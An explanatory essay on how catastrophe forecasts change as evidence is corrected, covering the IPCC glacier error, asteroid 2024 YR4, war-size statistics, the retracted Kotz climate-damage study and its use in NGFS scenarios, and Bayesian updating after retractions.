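# Checking and recalibrating catastrophe forecasts when the evidence changes

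## What a catastrophe forecast claims and how its evidence changes

A catastrophe forecast is a stated probability, date or size for an event that would do very large harm, such as an asteroid strike, a world war or the flooding of a populous coast. Its evidence base is the data, studies, models and assumptions that the forecasters used. That base usually changes long before anyone learns the outcome, and someone then has to work out how much of the forecast is still supported. Recalibration means changing a model's parameters, or a forecaster's probabilities, to fit the corrected or later evidence.

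Himalayan glaciers are a well-documented case. In its assessment, the IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel that reviews climate science, called the likelihood that these glaciers would disappear by 2035 "very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010) pointed out that this would require ice loss at 25 times the rate estimated for 1960 to 1999. They also found that the next sentence in the assessment was miscopied from a source that gave the year as 2350. Yale Climate Connections (2010) traced that source to a 1996 paper by V. M. Kotlyakov, who expected the area of all ice outside the polar regions to shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres, so the copying had changed the place as well as the date. A reviewer had spotted two errors in the passage before publication, but nobody fixed them. In January 2010, 25 years before the forecast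 date, the IPCC (2010) conceded that the date was "poorly substantiated" but stood by its wider conclusion that glacier loss would speed up during the century.

### The parts of a forecast

The 2035 claim is hard to check because it describes the event inconsistently. In one sentence the glaciers would disappear, and in the next they would shrink, which leaves some ice. Definitions of a large war also vary. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) counts a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, while *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) uses thresholds from half a million to 50 million casualties. A forecast of "a large war" could mean any of these, so it needs to specify a threshold. It also needs a deadline, because without one no outcome can count against it.

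The probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) for how strongly the forecaster expects the event. Odds express this as the ratio of the chance that the event happens to the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. That IPCC sentence gives no number for "very high", so a reader could take it to mean 70% or 99%.

Some forecasts estimate how large a catastrophe would be. In *Sea level much higher than assumed in most coastal hazard assessments*, Seeger and Minderhoud (2026) estimated that 77 to 132 million people would live below sea level if the sea rose by 1 metre relative to the land. This is a conditional forecast, meaning that it estimates what happens if a stated condition holds. They did not predict whether or when the sea would rise that much. A reader who wants an unconditional estimate needs to get the probability of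 the condition from another source.

Finally, what a forecast claims depends on which statistic it reports. The mean of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probability. The median is the value with a 50% chance on either side, and the mode is the single most likely value. These can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a dangerous technology will most likely arrive in 2031 but may well take decades longer. Her mode could be 2031, her median 2038 and her mean 2050. If a newspaper quoted her mode one year and her median the next, it would report a seven-year delay even though her forecast hadn't changed.

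Clauset found that the sizes of wars fit a power law, in which the chance of a war with x deaths falls off as x to the power −α, with α around 1.53. When α is 2 or less, the mean is infinite, so the average size of recorded wars never settles on a fixed value, however long the record gets. To illustrate power laws, Clauset imagines an America where heights follow one but the average height is the same as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

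### How the evidence changes

In the glacier case, someone made an error and someone else found it. Errors are common. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found flaws in roughly 11% of the statistical results, largely from rounding and transcription. Many such errors don't change a paper's conclusion, so a checker who finds one still has to work out whether it matters.

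Sometimes the authors or the journal withdraw a study, as happened to a prominent estimate of the economic damage from climate change. But retractions undercount bad work. The raw retraction rate in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical papers, was about 6 in 100,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which the rate would be between 100 and 1,000 in 100,000 if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones get.

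A data series can also change even when no one has made a mistake. To find out who lives below a future sea level, researchers need the height of the land and the present height of the sea. About 90% of the 385 studies that Seeger and Minderhoud reviewed took the height of the sea from a geoid, a model that approximates sea level from the Earth's gravity and rotation. Measured sea level along the coasts is higher, by 0.27 metres on average against one widely used geoid and by more than a metre in parts of the Indo-Pacific. The median gap was 0.19 metres; some very large local gaps raise the mean. Using the measured heights puts 48–68% more people below sea level after a 1-metre rise, so a correction can make a catastrophe forecast more severe. In their notes for journalists, Seeger and Minderhoud said that most of the studies had made no error as such but had used a common assumption that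 proved less accurate than people thought.

A notice attached to a paper can add information without changing the results. Seeger and Minderhoud (2026) published *Addendum* five months after the original paper to give the technical settings of their geoid models so that others could reproduce the work, and they reported no changed result.

Replacing the measuring instrument or reference scale differs from revising the data because old and new readings are no longer comparable. The gap is 0.27 metres when measured against the 1996 geoid, but 0.24 metres against its 2008 successor. Someone comparing an older coastal study with a newer one could mistake that 3-centimetre difference for a change in the coast.

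New observations are the most benign kind of change. Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in late 2024 and soon gave it a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) put that chance at 2.8% on 18 February 2025. It peaked at 3.1% and had fallen to 0.004% by 23 February, according to the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025). Better measurements caused both the rise and the fall. If the asteroid's possible positions on the 2032 date form a strip a hundred Earths long, with the Earth somewhere inside it, the chance of a hit is about 1%. If new measurements shorten the strip to fifty Earths and the Earth is still inside, the chance doubles. Once the Earth lies outside the strip, the chance drops to almost nothing. ESA called the rise an expected result, and in near misses the chance does usually rise before it falls. But the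 chance can't be expected to rise on average over all possible outcomes, because a forecaster who expects that should raise her probability now.

Astronomers had also given the same asteroid a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon that day, and this possibility remained open for another year. NASA (2026) ruled it out in March 2026, after the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid twice when it was too faint for any other telescope. The forecast changed because astronomers knew the orbit more precisely, not because the orbit had changed.

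A forecast can change because a better model becomes available, even if the data stay the same. Ord and colleagues divide a scientific argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. In their asteroid example, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity, and the model specifies whether to include only the Earth and the asteroid or also the Sun and the other planets. A researcher who adds a planet that mattered will get a different probability from the same telescope readings.

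Finally, an assumed condition can fail. The 2035 claim depended on warming continuing at the same rate. If warming had slowed sharply and the glaciers had remained, the forecast would no longer have applied, and their survival would not have shown that the IPCC was wrong about how ice responds to heat.

### False forecasts and weakened ones

A forecast has proved false when its deadline has passed, its condition held, and the event didn't happen (or did happen, if the forecasters had ruled it out). A weakened forecast has lost some of its support, but its outcome is still unknown. The 2035 claim is an extreme example of a weakened forecast. Cogley and colleagues flatly called it wrong because it conflicts with what researchers know about glaciers and climate. That evidence is a good reason to disbelieve the claim, but the outcome isn't due until 2035.

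A single outcome can prove a probability forecast false only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. The asteroid will miss Earth, but this does not make the 3.1% forecast of an impact false, because a forecaster who says 3.1% expects a miss about 97 times in 100. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will happen. Testing calibration requires many resolved questions, meaning forecasting questions whose outcomes are known.

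What should someone believe about the catastrophe itself once the argument for a forecast has failed? Ord and colleagues start from the observation that a calculated risk is always conditional on the soundness of the calculation. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion, there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance if so. The second term is then one in a million, and the overall risk is about a thousand times what the report gave. For a moderate risk the same allowance hardly matters; they put the difference at perhaps that between 10% and 10.001%.

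That holds while a flaw is only a possibility. When someone finds a fatal flaw, P(A) drops to zero and the forecast depends entirely on P(X | not A), which has to be estimated from evidence other than the failed argument. There was plenty of such evidence for the glaciers, and the correction removed the date but left most of the danger. The International Centre for Integrated Mountain Development (ICIMOD, 2023) found that glaciers in the Hindu Kush Himalaya could lose up to 80% of their volume by 2100.

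### Why waiting is a poor test

It might seem that time will sort good catastrophe forecasts from bad ones. For most of them it works far too slowly.

One forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance of happening within 75 years, another gives it 10%, and both think the risk is the same every year. The probability of getting through the 75 years without the catastrophe is therefore 0.99 for the first forecaster and 0.90 for the second. Twenty-five years is a third of that time, so the probability of getting through it is the cube root, which is 0.9967 for the first and 0.9655 for the second. If 25 years then pass without the catastrophe, that evidence can be weighed with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Here the ratio is 0.9967 divided by 0.9655, or about 1.03.

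A ratio of 1 would favour neither forecaster, and 1.03 only barely favours the first. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so an onlooker who began at even odds between the two forecasters would end at 1.03 to 1, a 50.8% probability that the first is right. The full 75 years without a catastrophe would raise the ratio only to 1.1, and reaching 10 would take about 1,800 quiet years. A catastrophe within the first 25 years would be much stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 10 in favour of the second forecaster. If the risk lies mostly in the later years, the early quiet years are even weaker evidence.

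The higher the probability a forecast gives to a catastrophe, the more strongly time without one counts against it. If the second forecaster had said 90%, the same 25 years would have counted against him by a ratio of about 2.

The dispute over the "long peace", the scarcity of very large wars since 1945, has the same problem with real data. Clauset simulated many histories in which the underlying risk of war never changed. He kept the starting years of the 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003 and gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as 1940–2003, which had five large wars in 64 years. Extending the simulations forward, he found that the post-war pattern would have to last about another 100 years to be distinguishable from chance by the usual statistical standard. The wait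 is longer for bigger wars. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* gives an average gap of 93 years between conflicts with more than 5 million casualties, so at a constant rate the chance of sixty years without one is roughly one half.

Other researchers do see a change. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists several studies that place a break around 1950, some of them using a broader sample of wars. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since Clauset rules out only a dramatic shift. Including smaller wars could also shorten the wait for evidence, because they are more frequent and so supply more evidence per decade, but this requires assuming that what holds for them also holds for the largest wars.

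Checkers of catastrophe forecasts have to make trades of this kind all the time. Their tests are indirect and use evidence that is available before the outcome:

- They trace a result to the data that carry it, by correcting or removing one input at a time and running the analysis again.
- They revise the probability by working out how much a corrected or withdrawn piece of evidence had been contributing to it.
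- They score the forecaster's resolved questions, with a rule that rewards accurate probabilities, to judge how far to trust the open ones.
- They compare the path that a model projected for things measurable along the way, such as population or temperature, with the data that came in later.
- They rerun an old model with the conditions that actually came about, which separates a wrong assumption from a wrong model.
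- Where no outcome can decide between rival models, they look for the assumptions that make the models disagree and ask how well other evidence supports each.
- After a change of measuring instrument, they put the old and new readings on one scale before looking for a trend.

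## Finding which data carry the result

A model's forecast can depend mostly on a handful of observations, even when the model was fitted to thousands. A sensitivity check identifies them. In the simplest version, an analyst removes one unit of data, such as a country, refits the model, records the new result, puts the unit back and repeats this for every other unit. Statisticians call this leave-one-out analysis, and the change in the result when a unit is removed is that unit's influence. The analyst then varies the method one choice at a time and checks whether the stated uncertainty accounts for correlated observations.

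Checks like these led researchers to retract, in December 2025, a prominent forecast of climate damage that they had published in *Nature* in April 2024. A small invented dataset makes it easier to see what went wrong.

### How one point can change a slope

Suppose five regions had between 1 and 10 weeks of extreme heat last year, and each lost some income. An analyst fits a straight line by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. A region's residual is the vertical gap between its actual loss and the line. The slope is 0.9, so each extra week of heat goes with a further loss of 0.9 percentage points.

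| Region | Weeks of heat | Income loss (%) | Residual | Slope without this region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.97 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| C | 3 | 3 | −0.1 | 0.90 |
| D | 4 | 2 | −2.0 | 0.90 |
| E | 10 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.00 |

Without region E, the slope is zero. The gap between the predictions with and without E grows when the analyst extrapolates. For a year with 20 weeks of heat, the line predicts a loss of 18.4% with E and 2.5% without it.

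Looking for large residuals would not have identified E, because an extreme point pulls the line towards itself and so shrinks its own residual. Region D has the largest residual but no influence on the slope, since its 4 weeks of heat equal the average.

There is a formula that gives the influence of each point without refitting the line:

slope with point i − slope without it = (xᵢ − x̄) × eᵢ / [S × (1 − hᵢ)]

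Here xᵢ is the point's weeks of heat, x̄ is the average, eᵢ is the residual, and S is the sum of the squared distances of all the x values from x̄. The leverage, hᵢ, measures how unusual the point's x value is and equals 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)²/S for n points. For region E, x̄ is 4, S is 50 and the leverage is 0.2 + 36/50 = 0.92. The influence is therefore 6 × 0.6 / (50 × 0.08) = 0.9, which is the entire slope. With several predictors, the change in the coefficients is (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢeᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), where X is the table of predictor values, xᵢ is the point's row written as a column, and hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ.

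Removing points one at a time can miss a shared error. If a sixth region, F, had exactly the same figures as E, the slope would be 0.94. Removing either region would leave it at 0.90, but removing both would reduce it to zero. If E and F belong to one country, and its statistical office made the same mistake in both, the analyst has to remove the whole country to see how much the slope depends on its figures.

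An influential point may still be correct. If E's figures are right, discarding them would be a mistake because they are the dataset's only evidence about severe heat. The leave-one-out result only shows whose figures the analyst should trace back to their source.

Automated screening can help in large datasets. In *Uncertain impacts on economic growth when stabilizing global temperatures* (2018), Pretis, Schwarz and colleagues screened for individual country-years that didn't fit their model. They found 81, when they would have expected 7 by chance, with a peak in the early 1990s. Possible explanations were measurement error and the collapse of the Soviet Union. These findings were a reason for caution about this kind of data six years before the *Nature* study.

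### The Kotz study

Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), wrote "The economic commitment of climate change". The study used climate and income data for more than 1,600 regions over the previous 40 years, according to Scimex's *Climate change is set to drop the world's income by 19%*, which carries the press summary and the later retraction notice. Most earlier work had used data for whole countries. Splitting each country into about 20 regions on average gave roughly ten times as many observations.

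They regressed each region's yearly economic growth on changes in climate variables, including average temperature, day-to-day temperature variability and rainfall. In the largest version of the model, each variable has ten lags, so growth in 2000 can depend on the weather in 2000 and in each of the previous ten years. The climate variables explain little of the variation in growth. Schötz (2025) reports in *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change* that the model explains 25.5% of the variation without them and 29.1% with all of them. Because they add so little, a few bad growth figures can change the result a lot.

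The lags are meant to capture how long a climate shock lasts, and the choice of lags greatly affects the forecast. Suppose each year's warming takes 0.5% off output. If the economy recovers within a year, output after 26 years is 0.5% lower than it would have been without the warming, but if it never recovers, output is about 12% lower. Kotz and colleagues estimated an effect between these extremes. In *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V*, a guide to climate scenarios for central banks, Ju, Anz and colleagues (2025) call persistence an unresolved question that strongly affects estimated damages.

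The headline result was that the world's income in 2049 would be 19% lower than it would be without further climate change, not 19% lower than today. If income would otherwise have grown from 100 to 180, a 19% loss would leave it at about 146. The paper estimated the damage at $38 trillion a year, six times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. It also described this loss as largely unavoidable, since the paths for high and low emissions would only become clearly distinguishable around 2049.

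### The Uzbekistan data

In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques of the study. In the first, Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang noted that the projected 62% loss of world output by 2100 was about three times what similar studies had found (Retraction Watch, 2025). When they left out Uzbekistan, one of roughly 80 countries in the data, the estimate came into line with the earlier studies. Slashdot's *Top Journal Retracts Study Predicting Catastrophic Climate Toll* gives the new figure as 23% if carbon emissions continue unabated.

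The cause was a mistaken currency conversion. According to PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), the Uzbek figures for 1995–1999 came from United Nations development reports and had been converted into local currency at market exchange rates instead of purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. The figures from 2000 onwards came from Uzbekistan's own statistical agency, so the series jumped between 1999 and 2000.

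A false jump in the recorded level of output produces a false growth rate. Suppose a region's output is steady at 100 but the data show 50 until 1999. Its recorded growth in 2000 is then 100%. Least squares shifts the coefficients to fit that growth to the region's weather in 2000 and the preceding years. A bad conversion is likely to affect all of a country's regions at once, as in the case of regions E and F, and the critics found the problem by removing the whole country.

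Agreement with earlier estimates is some evidence that 23% is closer to the truth than 62%. But those estimates aren't fully independent of the critics, since Hsiang co-wrote a well-known 2015 paper that also arrived at 23%. Even 23% was at the high end of opinion. Hsiang said that for the last decade most people considered a 20% reduction by 2100 "an insanely large number".

### Regions that move together

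Christof Schötz, who works at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK itself, wrote the second critique. He argued that the study's data contained far less information than the same number of independent observations would. If 20 regions of a country always grow and shrink together, an analyst learns no more from all 20 than from one.

In a linear regression, the uncertainty of the estimated coefficients is given by

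Cov(β̂) = (XᵀX)⁻¹ XᵀΣX (XᵀX)⁻¹

where Σ holds the variance of each observation's error and the covariance of each pair. Nobody observes these errors, so analysts estimate them from the residuals and have to assume that some pairs are uncorrelated. With clustered standard errors, they sort the observations into groups, allow any correlation within a group and assume none between groups. The result therefore depends on how they choose the groups.

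Kotz and colleagues treated each region as a group, which allowed for correlation between years in the same region but not between regions. Schötz found an average correlation in the residuals of only 0.03 between consecutive years, but 0.65 between regions of the same country. The correlation between regions was 0.76 in the United States and 0.79 in China.

When m observations have a correlation of ρ with each other, the variance of their average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. For 20 regions and a correlation of 0.65, the variance is 13.35 times as large. The 20 regions therefore provide about as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and the standard error should be about 3.7 times what it would be if the regions were independent. The exact factor in the Kotz regression differs because weather varies within a country, but the example shows that ignoring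 the correlation can make standard errors much too small.

Schötz then repeated the analysis with groups that kept a country's regions together. None of the coefficients for average temperature, the study's most important predictor, remained statistically significant. The year when damage under high and low emissions becomes distinguishable moved from 2049 to beyond 2100. He also tested how well different versions of the model predicted data he had held back. When he held back a country's regions together, models with few climate variables did better, and the best model often had none.

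Climate change may still damage the economy. A result that isn't statistically significant is compatible with large losses as well as with none. Schötz began by calling climate change a substantial risk to the global economy. He argued that this study didn't provide robust evidence of how large the losses would be.

### The revision and the retraction

The authors broadly agreed with the criticisms and posted a revised analysis in August 2025. They corrected the Uzbek data, dropped growth rates that spanned a change of data source, and added a term to absorb economic trends unrelated to climate. They also switched to Conley standard errors to estimate the uncertainty, which allow errors to be correlated within a chosen distance, here 500 kilometres. The table lists the authors' figures separately from the critics'. The authors' figures come from PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from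 climate change revised* (2025) and from the retraction notice.

| Quantity | Who recalculated it | Original | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss by 2100 if emissions continue unabated | Critics, leaving out Uzbekistan | 62% | 23% |
| Loss by mid-century | Authors | 19% | 17% |
| Likely range of the mid-century loss | Authors | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Yearly damage by mid-century | Authors | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
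| Damage compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2°C | Authors | 6 times | 5 times |
| Chance that damage differs between emission scenarios by 2050 | Authors | 99% | 90% |

The critics' drop looks much bigger than the authors', but the two can't be compared directly because they refer to different dates, and the critics removed Uzbekistan while the authors corrected its figures. The authors also changed the data and the model together, so the fall from 18.8% to 17.4% (before rounding) doesn't show the effect of the correction alone. PIK reported that when the authors left Uzbekistan out of the revised analysis, the estimates stayed within the main uncertainty range. That is an improvement, but the test isn't demanding, because the new mid-century range is wide enough to include an estimate of 7%.

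The dollar figure fell by 16%, about twice as much in relative terms as the percentage loss. The percentage is an average weighted by population, and the revised analysis shifts more of the loss to poor regions, where a given percentage is worth fewer dollars.

In the retraction notice, the 99% in the last row of the table is the chance that damage differs between emission scenarios. In an Associated Press report, St. John (2025) instead described it as the chance that repairing climate damage would cost more than building resilience, and gave the revised figure as 91%.

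The remaining dispute is about distant regions. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignores strong correlations between those in the same economic zone. PIK (2025) passed on the authors' reply to the outlet, which was that they chose a 500-kilometre cut-off because the correlations decay with distance, and that they also show results for a 1,000-kilometre cut-off and for grouping by country. Schötz's figures suggest how both sides could be right. Across all pairs of regions, correlation falls with distance because distant regions are mostly in different countries, but within a country it averages 0.65 for regions less than 1,000 kilometres apart and 0.66 for those further apart. These figures are for residuals from the original model, and the revised one may behave differently. But if the pattern holds, a 500-kilometre cut-off will miss much of the correlation in large countries,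 and the 6–31% range is still too narrow.

*Nature* had already corrected the paper once, in July 2024, because some figures appeared as decimals instead of percentage points. According to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), the journal decided that this time the changes went beyond a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. By then 168 papers had cited it. The revised version had not yet been peer reviewed, and the authors planned to resubmit it but gave no date. The repository page for *Author correction of "The economic commitment of climate change"* (2025) lists a newer version, but files posted there are not reviewed. If a journal accepts the revised paper, *Nature* is to add a link to it in the retraction notice.

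PIK maintains that the core findings hold: damages by mid-century are substantial, exceed the cost of cutting emissions, and fall hardest on poor regions that emitted little. The revised numbers support this if their uncertainty range is right. If dollar damages scale roughly with the percentage loss, a loss of 6% would still cost nearly twice as much as limiting warming. In separate research, *Climate damage projections beyond annual temperature* estimates losses of 10% of world output at 3°C of warming, and up to 17% in poorer, low-latitude countries. Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher* describes a 2026 review of recent research, which found that economists had substantially underestimated the damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide. PIK's director was on the review's editorial board, so the review isn't entirely independent of PIK.

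Critics argue that the study stood out from the literature because of bad data, and that its numbers shouldn't guide policy. In *Too Big to Fail*, Pielke (2025) calls the study fatally flawed. He says that with the Uzbek problem fixed, the estimated damages are not statistically different from zero at any point in the century. He also objects that the end-of-century projections assume implausibly high emissions.

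Both sides can be right, because they are defending different claims. Other studies support the claim that climate change will do serious economic damage, so it doesn't rest on the data from Uzbekistan. The 62% estimate did, and the 19% estimate came from the same faulty dataset. Anyone who now quotes 17% is relying on an analysis that was still awaiting peer review when the authors retracted the original paper, and whose error bars are in dispute.

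### The central bank scenarios

The estimate had meanwhile come into use in finance. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors, publishes scenarios that banks and regulators use to examine how climate change could affect the financial system. The scenarios need a damage function to convert warming into lost output. In November 2024, NGFS (2024) adopted the Kotz study's function for the fifth edition (Phase V) and described the function as integrating the latest scientific evidence. It covered more kinds of weather than the previous function and allowed for shocks that last several years.

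NGFS reports that estimated losses by 2050 are two to four times higher than in the previous edition of its scenarios. Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions* puts the estimated losses at 15% of world output by 2050 and 30% by 2100.

Some critics objected to relying on any single paper. A critique published by the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, cites a test of 800 plausible damage functions whose results ranged from large economic gains to large losses. Removing one country from one study does not test most of this uncertainty, so the choice of model needs its own sensitivity check.

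After the critiques appeared, the network added a notice to the page where NGFS (2024) had published the scenarios, describing the authors' revision as having "limited impacts on results". That was fair for the change from 19% to 17%, but the scenarios run to 2100, and the critics had found a drop of nearly two-thirds for that year.

A second notice, in November 2025, was more useful. In it, Ju and colleagues listed the outputs that incorporate the Kotz estimates:

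- everything from the "Integrated Physical Damages" scenarios of REMIND-MAgPIE, a model that links the economy with energy and land use;
- the "physical" and "combined" results of NiGEM, a macroeconomic model;
- the national output figures labelled "Kotz-Wenz".

The rest of Phase V was unaffected, including the estimates of losses from individual droughts, heatwaves, storms and floods, which dated from Phase IV. The network's short-term scenarios were also unaffected. A bank that had used only the projected carbon prices, for example, could generally keep using them, but one that had used the "combined" results had to reconsider them.

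On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to take it into account when applying Phase V results. It did not withdraw or replace the affected estimates. It promised an updated method in the next edition, due at the end of 2026, and said a new independent scientific committee would advise on future scenarios.

The effect on bank regulation may have been smaller than the publicity suggested. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists several regulators that had used the network's scenarios in stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a severe shock. The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Canada had used Phase II, Singapore's regulator Phase III, and Hong Kong's regulator and the Bank of Japan Phase IV. These editions all came out before the Kotz study, so none of those tests needed correcting because of it.

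## Revising a probability after evidence is corrected or withdrawn

People who had raised their estimate of climate damage because of the Kotz study had to decide how far to lower it after the authors retracted the paper. They can use Bayes' rule to work this out if they know how far the study had raised their estimate.

### Taking evidence back out

The rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, and it also works backwards. Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. A study then reports a result that is four times as probable if the catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. Her odds become 4 to 9, or 31%. Later the authors correct an error, and the corrected result is only 1.5 times as probable if the catastrophe is coming. To revise her forecast, she divides by the old ratio and multiplies by the new one:

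4/9 × 1.5/4 = 1.5/9

Her probability is now 14%.

Dropping to zero would be a mistake, because losing evidence for something isn't the same as gaining evidence against it. She should return to exactly 10% only if the study turns out to be worthless (a ratio of 1) and nothing else has changed. If independent evidence with a ratio of 3 had come in meanwhile, her odds would have been 12 to 9 before the study was withdrawn and 3 to 9 afterwards, which is 25%. A correction can also take her below 10%. If the corrected result is half as probable when the catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, her odds fall to 0.5 to 9, or about 5%.

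A claim can be true even if the study that supported it was fraudulent. In *Retractions*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2025) give the example of a retracted study on how personal contact changes people's opinions. Its evidence was fabricated, but Broockman and Kalla later ran a real experiment that supported one of its main hypotheses.

In practice, people adjust their estimates too little when evidence is withdrawn. Gonçalves and colleagues tested this with a box containing one "truth ball", either blue or yellow, and some "noise balls", half of them blue and half yellow. Participants saw the colours of several draws, but not which draws were noise, and estimated the chance that the truth ball was blue. They then either saw another draw or learned whether one of the earlier draws had been noise. Learning that a blue draw was noise should cancel its effect on the estimate, and so should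 a new yellow draw. But participants changed their estimates about 50% less, on average, after a retraction than after an equivalent new draw.

The proposed explanation is that retractions are harder to think about. A participant can treat a yellow ball as evidence directly, but to use the statement "that draw was noise" she has to remember the colour of the draw and work out what she would have believed without it. Participants took longer over retractions and made more errors. They did better when the retraction concerned the latest draw, because they could go back to their previous answer. The experiment deliberately left out politics, loyalty and fading memory, all of which could make real retractions even less effective. A forecaster who has written down the likelihood ratio she gave each study can at least remove a retracted study by dividing her current odds by its ratio.

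### Two studies of the same data

The division gives the wrong answer if the forecaster has counted the same evidence twice. Suppose a second team analyses the same data, gets the same result and also reports a ratio of 4. If she treats the studies as independent, she multiplies the ratios and gets odds of 16 to 9, or 64%. But if the first result guaranteed the second, the second adds no evidence, and she should have stayed at 31%.

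The correct formula for two pieces of evidence is

combined ratio = ratio of the first × ratio of the second, given the first

The last term is how much more probable the second result is if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, for someone who already knows the first result. A reanalysis with a better method could have exposed a flaw but didn't, so its ratio might be 1.2. That would make her probability 35%.

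Counting the same data twice also leads to errors when the data turn out to be wrong. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10% and treats two studies of the same data as independent. If she corrects the first study's likelihood ratio to 1.5 but leaves the second at 4, she ends at 40%. If she corrects both but still multiplies them, she ends at 20%. The right answer is 14%, because the studies share one set of data and the ratio of 1.5 should be applied only once. Someone who treated the Kotz paper and the central bank scenarios that used its damage function as two separate warnings would have made this mistake. Studies can also share a model or an assumption, which is harder to spot than a shared dataset.

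### What one error implies about other work

A serious error in one of a team's papers makes errors more likely in its other papers, even if nobody has found a mistake in them. Suppose 5% of teams are careless and make a serious error in half their papers, while the other teams make a serious error in 2% of their papers. A randomly chosen paper then has a 4.4% chance of a serious error. Once a checker finds such an error in one paper, the chance that the team is careless rises from 5% to 57%, and the chance of a serious error in another of its papers rises to 29%.

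This lowers the likelihood ratio of the second paper. Suppose its result has an 80% chance of appearing when the catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance when it isn't if the paper is sound, but a 50% chance either way if the paper is flawed. The ratio is 4 for a paper known to be sound, 3.7 for one with a 4.4% chance of error, and 2.5 for one with a 29% chance of error. With a prior of 10%, the second paper would have raised the probability of catastrophe to 29% before the discovery and to 22% after it.

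The numbers are invented, and in real cases a lot depends on the kind of error. A mistake in a shared dataset is a reason to doubt every study that used the data, including studies by other teams, but a weaker reason to doubt the original team's work with other data. Fabrication is a reason to doubt everything the fabricator has published. How hard people looked also matters. If dozens of critics go through a famous paper and find one mistake, that is weaker evidence of carelessness than a mistake in the first paper anyone checked.

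An unexpected event can also discredit a source. The Reactor Safety Study was the leading American estimate of reactor accident risks when the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had an accident in 1979. In *How Should We Revise Our Beliefs About Nuclear Power Safety*, Nordhaus (1979) estimated the chance of such a severe accident happening so soon if the study was right. His best estimate was 1 in 80, with a range from 1 in 17 to 1 in 625.

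The likelihood ratio also requires the chance of the accident if the study was wrong, which depends on what the alternative is. Suppose an onlooker was 90% confident in the study and thought the accident had a 50% chance of happening if the study was wrong. Nordhaus's best estimate would cut her confidence to 18%, while the ends of his range would cut it to 51% and 3%. The accident was clearly evidence against the study, but how strong that evidence was depends heavily on these uncertain inputs.

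Nordhaus also re-estimated the risk of an accident that kills at least one person. The study had put it at 32 per million reactor-years, and he put it at about 2,000. He used maximum likelihood, which finds the risk that makes the observed record most probable, without using prior beliefs. A Bayesian who gave the study's estimate some weight would normally arrive at a figure between the two.

### Revisions that anyone could have predicted

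Long before the outcome is known, a checker can test a series of revisions by seeing whether the earlier ones help predict the later ones. If the forecaster is using her information well, they should not, because a forecaster who expects her probability to rise should raise it now.

Suppose some news should move a forecaster's probability from 10% to 30%, but she dislikes sudden changes, so she goes to 20% this month and 30% the next. Anyone who knew her habits could have predicted the second step from the first. Over many forecasts, this habit produces a positive correlation between consecutive revisions, which is a sign of under-reaction. A negative correlation means that she tends to take back part of each revision, which suggests over-reaction.

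In *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003) show that rational revisions to a forecast of a number, such as the inflation rate on a given date, must be unpredictable. The error in today's forecast equals the sum of all the revisions still to come, because the last revision brings the forecast to the true value. A rational forecaster's errors are unpredictable, so the last revision must be unpredictable. The sum of the last two revisions must be unpredictable as well, and therefore so must the second-to-last. The same argument applies to each earlier revision. A rational forecast should therefore approach the outcome along a jagged path. A smooth path suggests that the forecaster is responding to news slowly, even though it may look more competent.

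Economic forecasters have often been slow to absorb news. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) examined forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between revisions in 50 of 51 tests, meaning that one revision tended to be followed by another in the same direction. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984), an earlier study of about 1,200 forecast adjustments from 1978 to 1982, also found slow updating, as if forecasters were reluctant to look inconsistent.

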